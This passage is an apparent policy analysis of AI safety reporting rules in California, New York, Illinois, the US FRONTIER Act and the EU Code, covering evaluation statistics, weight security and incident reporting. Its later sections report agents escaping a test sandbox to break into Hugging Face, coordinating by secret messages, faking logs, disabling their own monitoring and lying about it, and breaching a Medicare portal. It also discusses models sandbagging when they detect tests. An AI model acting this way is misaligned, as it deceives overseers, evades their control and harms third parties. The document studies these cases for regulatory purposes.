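The first row is realistic. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, the AI Security Institute gave three older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, only five runs each at the full 100-million-token budget. None of them finished the attack, which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete. On pass-or-fail results alone, any of the three could have had a success rate of 45%. The step counts make this much less likely, because even the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of only 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. Partial progress is often more informative than the final score, and a developer can report it without further testing.

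How low a success rate needs to be depends on how much money, time and material each attempt takes, and on whether failures are noticed. A cyberattack that works 1% of the time is a serious problem if each attempt costs $50 and nobody notices the failures. In biology, an attempt can take weeks and use up materials, so a low success rate offers more protection.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that attackers are no more skilful than the testers. More attempts can't fix poor elicitation, because they only give a more precise estimate of how the model performs at the testers' level of effort.

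A null result also becomes less reliable as people find better ways to use a model. EU signatories must update the Model Report if new developments materially undermine their tests, and must generally update it at least every six months for their most capable models. The US texts have no equivalent requirement for a model that hasn't changed.

### A large trial with an uncertain answer

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best public test of whether AI helps novices in a real biology laboratory. In this randomised trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them internet access and the leading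 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). The other 76 had only the internet, with chatbots blocked.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. A California transparency report could still summarise this result as "AI did not help". There are some hints of a benefit. People with AI got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and when the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range of 0.74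 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The choice of outcome can also determine whether a developer must act. On the cell-growing task alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This gap of 13.5 percentage points narrowly missed statistical significance. A developer that had promised to act if AI users did at least 10 points better would have had to act on this task's result, but not on the combined result of the three tasks. A developer should therefore name both the outcome and the threshold before it runs the test.

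The trial measured models from mid-2025, and the results came out six months after it ended. Developers release new models faster than that, so they can't run a trial like this before every release. They will mostly rely on written tests and benchmarks. Models were already beating experts on those when the novices in this trial were struggling in the laboratory. A report should therefore make clear whether a score comes from people doing the work or from a model answering questions about it.

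### Do outside tests support OpenAI's "Critical" rating?

Under OpenAI's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework, a model is rated "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that preliminary results were too strong to rule out this level. It then classified the model as Critical, which meant OpenAI had to add safeguards before release.

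The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a test that is mainly relevant to the second route. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a reviewed security design and no planted way in. The models had to find and use an attack path without human help. The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

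GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. By the same calculation as before, 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least 78% in this setting. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April, when the institute reported that a model had for the first time completed "The Last Ones", which has a small, weakly defended network.

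The setting was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. A real company might notice an intruder in that time, though many would not.

A second outside evaluation gives a more mixed picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware and sorted the challenges by difficulty:

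| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra is clearly much better than Sol, but it solved no Elite challenge, which is some evidence against the first route to Critical. The difficulty labels look unreliable, since Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. Irregular also reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges "at least once", which is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

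These results make the Critical rating look reasonable, particularly since OpenAI's standard was whether it could rule that level out. But they confirm a rating that was already high. Outside evaluators would be more useful for checking a developer that had rated its model as safe, because developers have a commercial reason to give that rating. The EU Code generally requires such a check, but California's law does not.

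### Models that recognise a test

Newer models increasingly write, in their reasoning before answering, that they seem to be in a test. This could make the results less reliable, because a model that behaves differently under test may look safer than it is. It might refuse a request it would otherwise accept, or deliberately do poorly on a task it could complete.

The Code's definition of "deception" includes a model "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", and signatories must use methods that minimise such deception. The US texts don't mention this problem in their rules on test results.

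It undermines some results more than others. A model that breaks into a network 12 times out of 12 has the ability, whatever it believed about the situation. If a model fails 20 times, it might have chosen to fail, and the 14% limit no longer holds because the calculation assumes that the model tried equally hard in the test and outside it.

Developers could report how often a model mentioned being tested and whether its scores differed when it did. The Code's random samples let the AI Office check these figures, but five samples are too few to do so reliably. If a model mentions being tested in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that none of the five samples will show it. The AI Office would need about 30 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does. Even then, a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The check also depends on people being able to read the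 model's reasoning, so it is sensible that the Code gives less legible reasoning as an example of a change that signatories should report.

### Should developers keep hazardous results confidential?

Publishing everything from a red-team test would be a mistake. A transcript of a successful network attack gives attackers instructions, and a list of the laboratory steps on which a model gives good advice shows them when to trust it. Publishing test questions can also spoil them, because they may end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory.

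This argument supports withholding tasks and transcripts, but not the number of attempts, the model version or whether the safeguards were on, because none of those details would help anyone build a weapon. Hong and colleagues published the design and numbers of a trial on virus production, and the UK institute did the same for a successful cyberattack.

A regulator can also receive test results that are too dangerous to publish. EU signatories must give the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, unless national security law requires them, and may use a secure channel. The AI Act's confidentiality rules then apply, according to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. This still carries some risk, because a regulator that collects the most dangerous results from every company becomes an attractive target for spies. The regulator also needs staff who can understand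 the results. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

The US redaction rules for plans also apply to transparency reports, so California doesn't automatically receive what a developer removes. The FRONTIER Act would do better by giving the government an unredacted copy, but that copy would add only the redacted text to what the developer published. If a developer wrote two vague sentences about its biology tests and redacted nothing, the government would receive the same two sentences.

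## What must be reported about cybersecurity and model weights?

Most of the safeguards that red-teamers test work only while the developer keeps possession of the model weights, the numbers learned in training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies of 12 companies, makes this point about safeguards on deployed models.

Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other hardware, without the filters on the developer's servers. The developer can't see the thief's requests or ban the thief's account. The weights retain the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but the thief can undo it with further training.

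A company also can't recall a stolen model the way it can change a stolen password. The theft matters less as better models appear, and thieves would have to buy or rent expensive hardware to run a very large model. But neither fact helps much in the first months, when the stolen model may be better at cyberattacks than anything else criminals can use without restrictions.

### What each regime requires

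California's statute requires a large developer's plan to describe its cybersecurity practices for "unreleased model weights". These must cover unauthorised modification as well as transfer, because an attacker could tamper with a model, for example by training a hidden behaviour into it. New York's amended act has almost the same wording, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, adds that New York developers must describe their measures "in detail". The Illinois law is also a close copy of California's.

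| Regime | What the developer must protect | Against what | Must it name the attacker? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Unreleased weights | Unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders or outsiders | No |
| New York | Unreleased weights | Much the same | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Nonpublic weights | Unauthorised modification or transfer | No |
| EU Code | The model and its physical infrastructure | Unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft | Yes |

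The difference between "unreleased" and "nonpublic" could matter if a developer gives a bank a copy of the weights to run on the bank's own servers, under a contract that forbids sharing. The developer could argue that it has released those weights, so its California plan needn't cover them. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would cover them because they are clearly still nonpublic. A developer could even argue that California's wording excludes any model already on sale, although the more natural reading is that weights stay unreleased while customers can use the model only through the developer's servers.

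The US texts also do not cover an intruder who breaks in and runs the model in place, without its filters, because the intruder has neither modified nor transferred the weights. The EU Code covers this case because it includes unauthorised access. None of the US provisions on weights covers distillation, in which a rival trains a copy on a large number of the model's answers without accessing the weights. xAI's policy still treats distillation as a security problem, because it can reproduce advanced capabilities with far less computing power than the original took.

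The Code's main addition is a "Security Goal". Kodama and Chen explain that each signatory must specify which attackers its security should stop, taking account of its models' current and expected capabilities. The goal must cover at least outside attackers who don't work for a state, and insiders. Under the Code, the model itself can be an insider threat, since a model with access to company systems might copy its own weights elsewhere.

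Signatories must then adopt measures that meet the goal, and may tighten them as a model's development progresses. The Code's appendix lists measures such as recording every place where a copy of the weights is stored, encrypting the weights, restricting entry to buildings, checking staff backgrounds and having outsiders review security. Signatories can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

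The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, was more direct than the current US texts. It required companies to tell the federal government who owned and possessed the weights of their most powerful models, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected those weights.

### When a developer publishes the weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which ends the duty to protect them because the weights are no longer unreleased or nonpublic. The EU Code's security commitment likewise lasts only until the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The Code also exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

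These provisions therefore require a developer to protect the weights from theft, but they don't prevent it from publishing them. The part of the plan on release decisions covers whether publication is safe. The security duty applies until publication, which is sensible because if the weights were stolen during training, the developer could no longer control whether they became public.

The regimes differ on whether publishing a model's weights requires a new transparency report. If a developer offers a model through its website in March and publishes the weights in September, the September release would almost certainly be a substantial modification under the FRONTIER Act, so the developer would have to report again.

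In California, the developer must report on a new or "substantially modified" model, and its own plan determines what counts as substantially modified. The weights it publishes in September are the same ones it was using in March, so it could plausibly publish them without a new report, even though nobody can monitor users or withdraw the model once the weights are public.

### How strong an attacker?

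Outsiders can't learn much from a list of security measures unless they know which attackers the measures should stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, sets out the most widely used scale. It defines five security levels by the attacker that a system at each level could probably withstand. The right-hand column shows roughly where some companies' stated aims fell in December 2025. Google DeepMind based its levels on RAND's, and the placements for Anthropic and Microsoft are approximate.

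| Level | Attacker | Companies' stated aims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Google DeepMind, for its first thresholds on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders | Anthropic and Microsoft, for models with dangerous capabilities; Google DeepMind, for models that substantially speed up AI research |
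| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable hacking organisations, mainly state agencies | Google DeepMind, for models that automate AI research, if the whole field does the same |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | |

The "ASL-3" standard in Anthropic's policy at the time covered attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but it covered attacks by state programmes only when they used broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover a foreign intelligence service that targeted Anthropic and developed a new method of attack. The company activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that its latest model could help develop biological weapons. It replaced the policy in February 2026.

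OpenAI listed types of security practice, such as access management and auditing, without specifying which attackers they were meant to stop. Its legal plan of May 2026 does the same. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which would let it justify almost any gap in security by citing cost.

The same security level number can also mean different things in different frameworks. G42's level 2 should make theft highly unlikely even by state-sponsored groups, whereas RAND's level 2 wouldn't stop a capable criminal gang. A report that gives a level should therefore also describe the attackers it is meant to stop.

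Google DeepMind's choice of level 2 for weapons risks is debatable. Its threshold concerns help for people with low to medium resources, who probably couldn't defeat level 2 security themselves. But a more capable thief could steal the model and sell it or put it online. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, sketched a US regime with a more demanding target. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws, would have to defend against nation-states, with requirements at around levels 3 and 4.

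Outside assessors have mostly judged what companies write. SaferAI rated G42's description of its security levels far above OpenAI's, but that score measures how clear the description is, not whether G42's weights are harder to steal. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of frontier companies who described a lax attitude to safety and security. Their accounts are some evidence of what companies do, but they are old and come from people who had left.

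### What a security report could contain

NIST's catalogue lists about 1,000 ordinary cybersecurity controls, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023). A report covering all of them would be unreadable. Six kinds of evidence bear most directly on the security of the model weights, and a developer could safely publish part of each.

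| Evidence | Could be public | For the regulator or auditor only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can reach the weights | Number of people, and the approval they need | Names and accounts |
| Encryption | The standard used, and whether it covers weights in use | Where the keys are |
| Limits on outgoing data | That a limit exists | The limit and the alarm settings |
| Insider vetting | Which roles need background checks | Records for a sample of staff |
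| Penetration tests | Who tested, for how long, with what starting access, and whether they reached the weights | The route they took |
| Logs | How long the company keeps them, and how quickly staff review alerts | The logs |

Access lists need to include software as well as people. Amazon requires engineers to belong to particular permission groups and log in with a hardware token before they can work with model data. But an automated training job or an AI agent may also be able to read the weights, and a count of employees would not include it.

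Encryption protects weights on a stolen disk better than weights in a running model, because the computer must decrypt them to use them. A developer could truthfully report that it encrypts all stored weights even though an intruder on a server running the model can read them unencrypted. A useful report would therefore cover storage, transfer and use separately. Some hardware can protect data during use, and Amazon says its computing nodes have this feature.

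Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights without blocking normal use, because weights are large and the text a model produces is small. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At a gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about four and a half hours. If the servers that hold the weights can send out only 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than 18 days, which gives staff a reasonable chance to notice. Compressing the weights or sending some of the data by a second route would shorten this. The exact limit and alarm settings should stay private, since a thief who knew them could copy slowly enough to avoid setting off the alarms. Microsoft expected in its policy to need physical limits of this kind for its highest-risk models but had not committed to them.

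Insiders can get around many of these controls because they have legitimate access. Background checks help a little, but requiring a second person to approve each access probably helps more, since a spy would then have to deceive or recruit a colleague. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the US government could open some of its vetting programmes to AI companies, which can't easily find out whether an applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service.

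Penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, come closest to measuring security directly. A report of one needs the same details as a report of a model test, including how many testers there were, how long they had and what access they started with. Without them, "The testers did not reach the weights" could describe two people who spent three days outside the network or ten who spent two months with an employee's password.

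Logs are the main evidence for everything else a developer reports about security. An auditor can use them to check who opened the weights and whether anyone approved it, but only if the administrators under examination can't edit them.

### Turning a promise into a claim that an auditor can test

xAI's policy, as METR quoted it, claims that the company has "appropriate information security standards" that would stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. This is better than most such sentences because it names an attacker. An auditor still couldn't test it. A lone hacker and a criminal group with $5 million are both motivated non-state actors, and the sentence doesn't indicate whether the attacker has help from inside. Almost the only thing that could prove it false is a theft.

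A company could instead write:

> From January to March, at most 40 people and 12 software accounts could read the weights of our most capable model, and every access needed a second person's approval. In the same period, an outside team that started with an ordinary engineer's login tried for six weeks to copy a decoy weight file off our network and failed.

The auditor would take the access list from the system, not from a spreadsheet the security team had prepared, and compare it with staff records to find people who had left but still had access. The auditor would also pick 60 accesses at random and look for the approval for each. If 5% of all accesses lacked an approval, the chance of finding at least one unapproved access in the sample would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. For the last claim, the auditor would read the outside team's contract and report, and check that the decoy was protected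 by the same controls as the real weights.

The new version is a weaker claim than the original because it covers only one team over three months, and a better team might have succeeded. But if it were false, someone could discover that without waiting for a theft.

This matters most in California. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The objection applies especially to security, because anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a public model, but outsiders can't lawfully try to break into a data centre. Self-certification is a poor substitute for outside checks, because Mitch and colleagues report that US defence contractors that certified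 their own cybersecurity did not consistently have the required controls when audited.

### Could the reports help thieves?

Developers can reasonably object that attackers would want to steal a detailed security report. A spy could use a list of the people who can read the weights to decide whom to bribe or blackmail, and a penetration test report may describe a way in that still works. Ee and colleagues worried about the same problem with databases of attack techniques, and advised the databases' owners to consider limiting public access.

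California avoids much of this risk by collecting very little. Developers keep the unredacted plans, so the state has no central store of security details for thieves to target. The state does collect internal-use summaries, which the Office of Emergency Services must restrict to staff with a specific need to know.

On-site inspection gives outsiders more information without creating more copies. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer require its compliance auditor to read sensitive material on the premises and forbid the auditor from copying it, removing it or taking notes. These rules protect the weights, but a ban on notes makes it harder for auditors to work carefully or defend their conclusions later. The bill is stricter with the very largest developers, whose security rules for their licensed assessors must be "narrowly tailored". The assessors must also report any material limit on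 their access.

The bill is less clear about whether the government would receive a full or a redacted audit report. The duty to send the Under Secretary unredacted copies seems to cover the audit report, which the developer must publish with redactions. But the audit provisions call for the developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted report. Congress should settle this before it passes the bill, because an audit report could contain the most useful written account of a company's weaknesses.

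The bill's need-to-know rule covers incident reports and internal-use summaries but not the unredacted copies, which developers would submit under a different subsection. The Under Secretary must set up a secure way to submit assessors' reports "and other sensitive information", and could use it to protect those copies. State attorneys general who opt in would also receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries, so a thief might have several dozen offices to target.

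The objection is strongest for weaknesses that a company hasn't yet fixed. A regulator could let inspectors see those only on site and require a written account after the repair, when the account would be much less useful to a thief. The objection is weak for the number of people with access, the length of a penetration test or the kind of attacker the company expects to stop, because a capable thief would learn little from these details. Without them, outsiders can't tell a well-protected model from a badly protected one.

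## Which incidents and internal uses must be reported?

If a spy stole the weights of a frontier model tomorrow, California's frontier law would not require the developer to report the theft unless it led to an injury. The California Legislature defined four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury
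- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A developer usually can't see what a thief does with a stolen model, so it may never learn that the theft has become reportable. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's bill both copy the definition.

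The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the same four categories but drops the injury condition for stolen weights and loss of control. Developers would have to report either one even if nobody was hurt.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists harms and sets a reporting deadline for each. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days (see also the law firm BCLP's note, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The deadline is 15 days for the remaining harms, which include serious harm to one person's health, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

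| Event | Three states | FRONTIER Act | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights stolen, nobody hurt | No report | Report | Report |
| Loss of control, nobody hurt | No report | Report | Only if it leads to a listed harm |
| Loss of control kills one person | Report | Report | Report |
| Model deceives its developer, no harm | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as the states | Probably no report |
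| Criminals use a model to do $200 million of damage | No report | No report | Report |

The last row assumes that the model stayed under its developer's control and that nobody stole it. Under the US texts, the damage would then be too small to count.

### When does the clock start?

| Regime | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | 15 days | discovers the incident |
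| New York | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
| Illinois | 72 hours | learns facts that support a reasonable belief |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | learns facts that support a reasonable belief |
| EU Code | 2 to 15 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |

The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose a developer finds strong signs on 1 March that it lost control of an agent and that the agent injured someone, but doesn't confirm this until 22 March. In Illinois the report is due on 4 March. California's statute doesn't define "discovering", so the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on 22 March and has until 6 April.

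Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes New York's 72-hour deadline and "reasonably believe" trigger as a late win for legislators, because Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15 days. The final wording starts the clock at the developer's determination that an incident occurred "or" at its reasonable belief that one did. A developer could argue that it complies by reporting within 72 hours of its formal determination, even if it had strong evidence weeks earlier. A court would probably reject this argument because it would make the "reasonably believe" trigger useless. Illinois avoids the problem by having only one starting point.

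All three states also require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. However, this duty applies only to a "critical safety incident", and most types of critical safety incident require that harm has already happened. If a terrorist group stole a model and announced an attack for the following week, the theft wouldn't yet qualify, so the 24-hour duty wouldn't apply. The FRONTIER Act would close this gap by counting the theft itself as an incident.

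### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The agents escaped from a test environment that was meant to have no internet access.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the intruders carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents had found a message board they used to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

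| 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity |
| June to July | Agents gain internet access during an internal test |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 10 August | A California official testifies that the event was not reportable |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to extend its law |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, publish an outside investigation |

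The official, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He was clearly right about three of the four categories. There is no sign that anyone stole a frontier model's weights, and the financial harm was far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI arguably lost control of its models, but the intrusion caused no death or bodily injury.

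The deception category is harder to rule out. Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed it clause by clause in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for LawAI, a legal research group, and still concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

In July, they first asked whether the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. At that time, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing or had simply used every available means to solve the task. The outside investigation later found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly plain case of deceiving whoever reads it, so the deception element now looks much easier to satisfy.

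The law's exemption for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and Arnold and Llerena thought the exemption arguably did not apply. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading is too broad. The exemption better fits an earlier case KQED describes, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, but it also found a way to reach the wider internet, which it had not been asked to do, and the exemption might not cover those extra steps.

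The remaining requirement is that the event show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to meet. A break-in with limited damage is far less serious than 50 deaths. They also note that most improvements in capability raise the possible consequences of an AI's actions, so greater hacking ability can't be enough by itself to meet the requirement. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. Hundreds of agents did both at once, which seems like reasonable evidence that the risk was higher than people had thought. The statute doesn't specify how large the increase must be or what baseline to use.

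Snow testified before the outside investigation came out, so the public case for reporting is now stronger. The office still defends a narrow reading. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape as a loss of control, even without an injury or proof of deception. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that it kept control because it could shut the agents down at any time. That argument would be weak for any period when OpenAI didn't know what the agents were doing. The 72-hour reporting period would have started when OpenAI had good reason to believe the agents had escaped, which may have been before they attacked Hugging Face.

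The intrusion also looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code, which would require OpenAI to report it within five days of learning that its models were involved. OpenAI might have disputed whether this duty covered an unreleased model, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, had already been released.

A related case shows that the European duty can produce a report where California's did not. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message each other. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the European Commission (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The Commission wouldn't disclose the filing date, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the AI Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

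### What the report would have contained

Even if the Hugging Face intrusion had been reportable in California, the state might have received only a paragraph. The form requires little beyond the date, a "short and plain statement" and the reasons the event qualifies. The developer may amend its report if it learns more but doesn't have to. The same is true in New York and Illinois. The lack of a duty to update is a bigger problem with a 72-hour deadline, since a developer often knows little after three days.

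Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report would leave open: how hard it was to escape the test environment, whether the instructions put strong pressure on the models to succeed, how long OpenAI took to notice, how quickly it warned Hugging Face, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. The answers would largely settle whether the event was a freak accident or a warning about how these models usually behave.

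The outside investigation answered only some of these questions. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine the extent of the security failures or how well OpenAI had responded. California's attorney general has since opened his own investigation.

The EU requires much more information. Signatories must report the timeline, the harm, who was affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective action and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The FRONTIER Act would start with roughly California's short list but let the Under Secretary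 add to it by regulation.

The public will see even less, only an anonymised yearly summary that California's Office of Emergency Services must produce from 1 January 2027, according to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. New York's summaries start a year later, and Illinois's a year after that, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*. California currently reads its law as not requiring OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, so the state's first summary may not count it.

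### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

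The deception category fits these events poorly, even though it seems designed for them. If an agent openly switches off a monitor because it thinks it has permission, it has subverted monitoring without deceiving anyone. So the case without a false denial probably falls outside the definition.

The false denial comes closer to qualifying, but the statute requires deceptive techniques used "to subvert the controls or monitoring", and this agent lied after weakening them. OpenAI could argue that the agent used the lie to conceal the act, not to carry it out. A regulator could reply that the lie helped keep the monitoring weak, because staff who believed the lie would see no need to repair anything. That reply is much less convincing if OpenAI had already restored the monitoring when the agent lied.

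Both agents were apparently doing ordinary work, so the evaluation exemption is unlikely to apply. The main obstacle is again the requirement that the incident materially increased catastrophic risk, and whether it did depends on the details. Disabling one log on a test server would hardly qualify, but the case would be much stronger if an agent disabled the system that monitors the company's most capable model.

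The FRONTIER Act wouldn't clearly solve this, because it keeps the deception category unchanged and disabling one monitor may not count as loss of control. The EU Code wouldn't require a separate report unless a listed harm followed. So these cases could go unreported under all five regimes, even though they are useful warnings before anything terrible happens.

### What late notice means

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

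The gap was at least nine weeks, counting from the last day of June to the first day of September. During that time, OpenAI had not told the people running the portal that they needed to look for other intruders, fix the weakness or check whose records the agent had reached. Evidence can also disappear. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that information about the lead-up to an incident is often "easily lost, overwritten, or fragmented".

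A shorter deadline in the US laws wouldn't have helped Australia much. The state definitions generally exclude a data breach that injures nobody. If the breach had been reportable in California, the report would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. That list doesn't include foreign governments or the victim. Under the FRONTIER Act, the report would go to the Under Secretary and the state attorneys general who opt in. None of the US incident-reporting provisions requires the developer to warn the victim of an attack by its model, although other laws may.

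A reporting deadline also has no effect until the developer notices what its agent did. It is unclear from the dates of the Medicare breach when OpenAI found out. If OpenAI found out only in late August, a report in early September could have met California's 15-day deadline, had the law applied. This is why the EU Code also requires signatories to look for incidents. They must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other third parties a clear way to report incidents to them.

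California has a weaker version of this. Any member of the public can report an incident to the state, as Hugging Face could have done in July. But the state must review reports from developers, while it "may" review those from anyone else.

### Proposals to amend California's law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had supported only after the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to request changes to the law.

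OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

| Event | Would OpenAI's wording cover it? |
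| --- | --- |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Yes |
| Medicare portal breach | Very likely |
| Takeover of a dormant German wiki | Doubtful, if it held nothing confidential |
| Agents weakening OpenAI's own monitoring | No |
| Theft of OpenAI's weights by a person | No |

The proposal would have been an improvement because it drops the injury condition and doesn't depend on what a model intended. The word "could" also helps, since it seems to include failed attempts. But the definition closely fits the incident that had just embarrassed OpenAI. It covers attacks on other companies and leaves out failures inside the developer, which may give earlier warning.

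OpenAI made its request in the final days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. Neither the governor's office nor Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had responded to Politico about the proposal. In September, Mission Local still described the original reporting rules.

Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but his claim is hard to test because the bill never took effect. It would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment before the agents did.

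### Internal-use summaries

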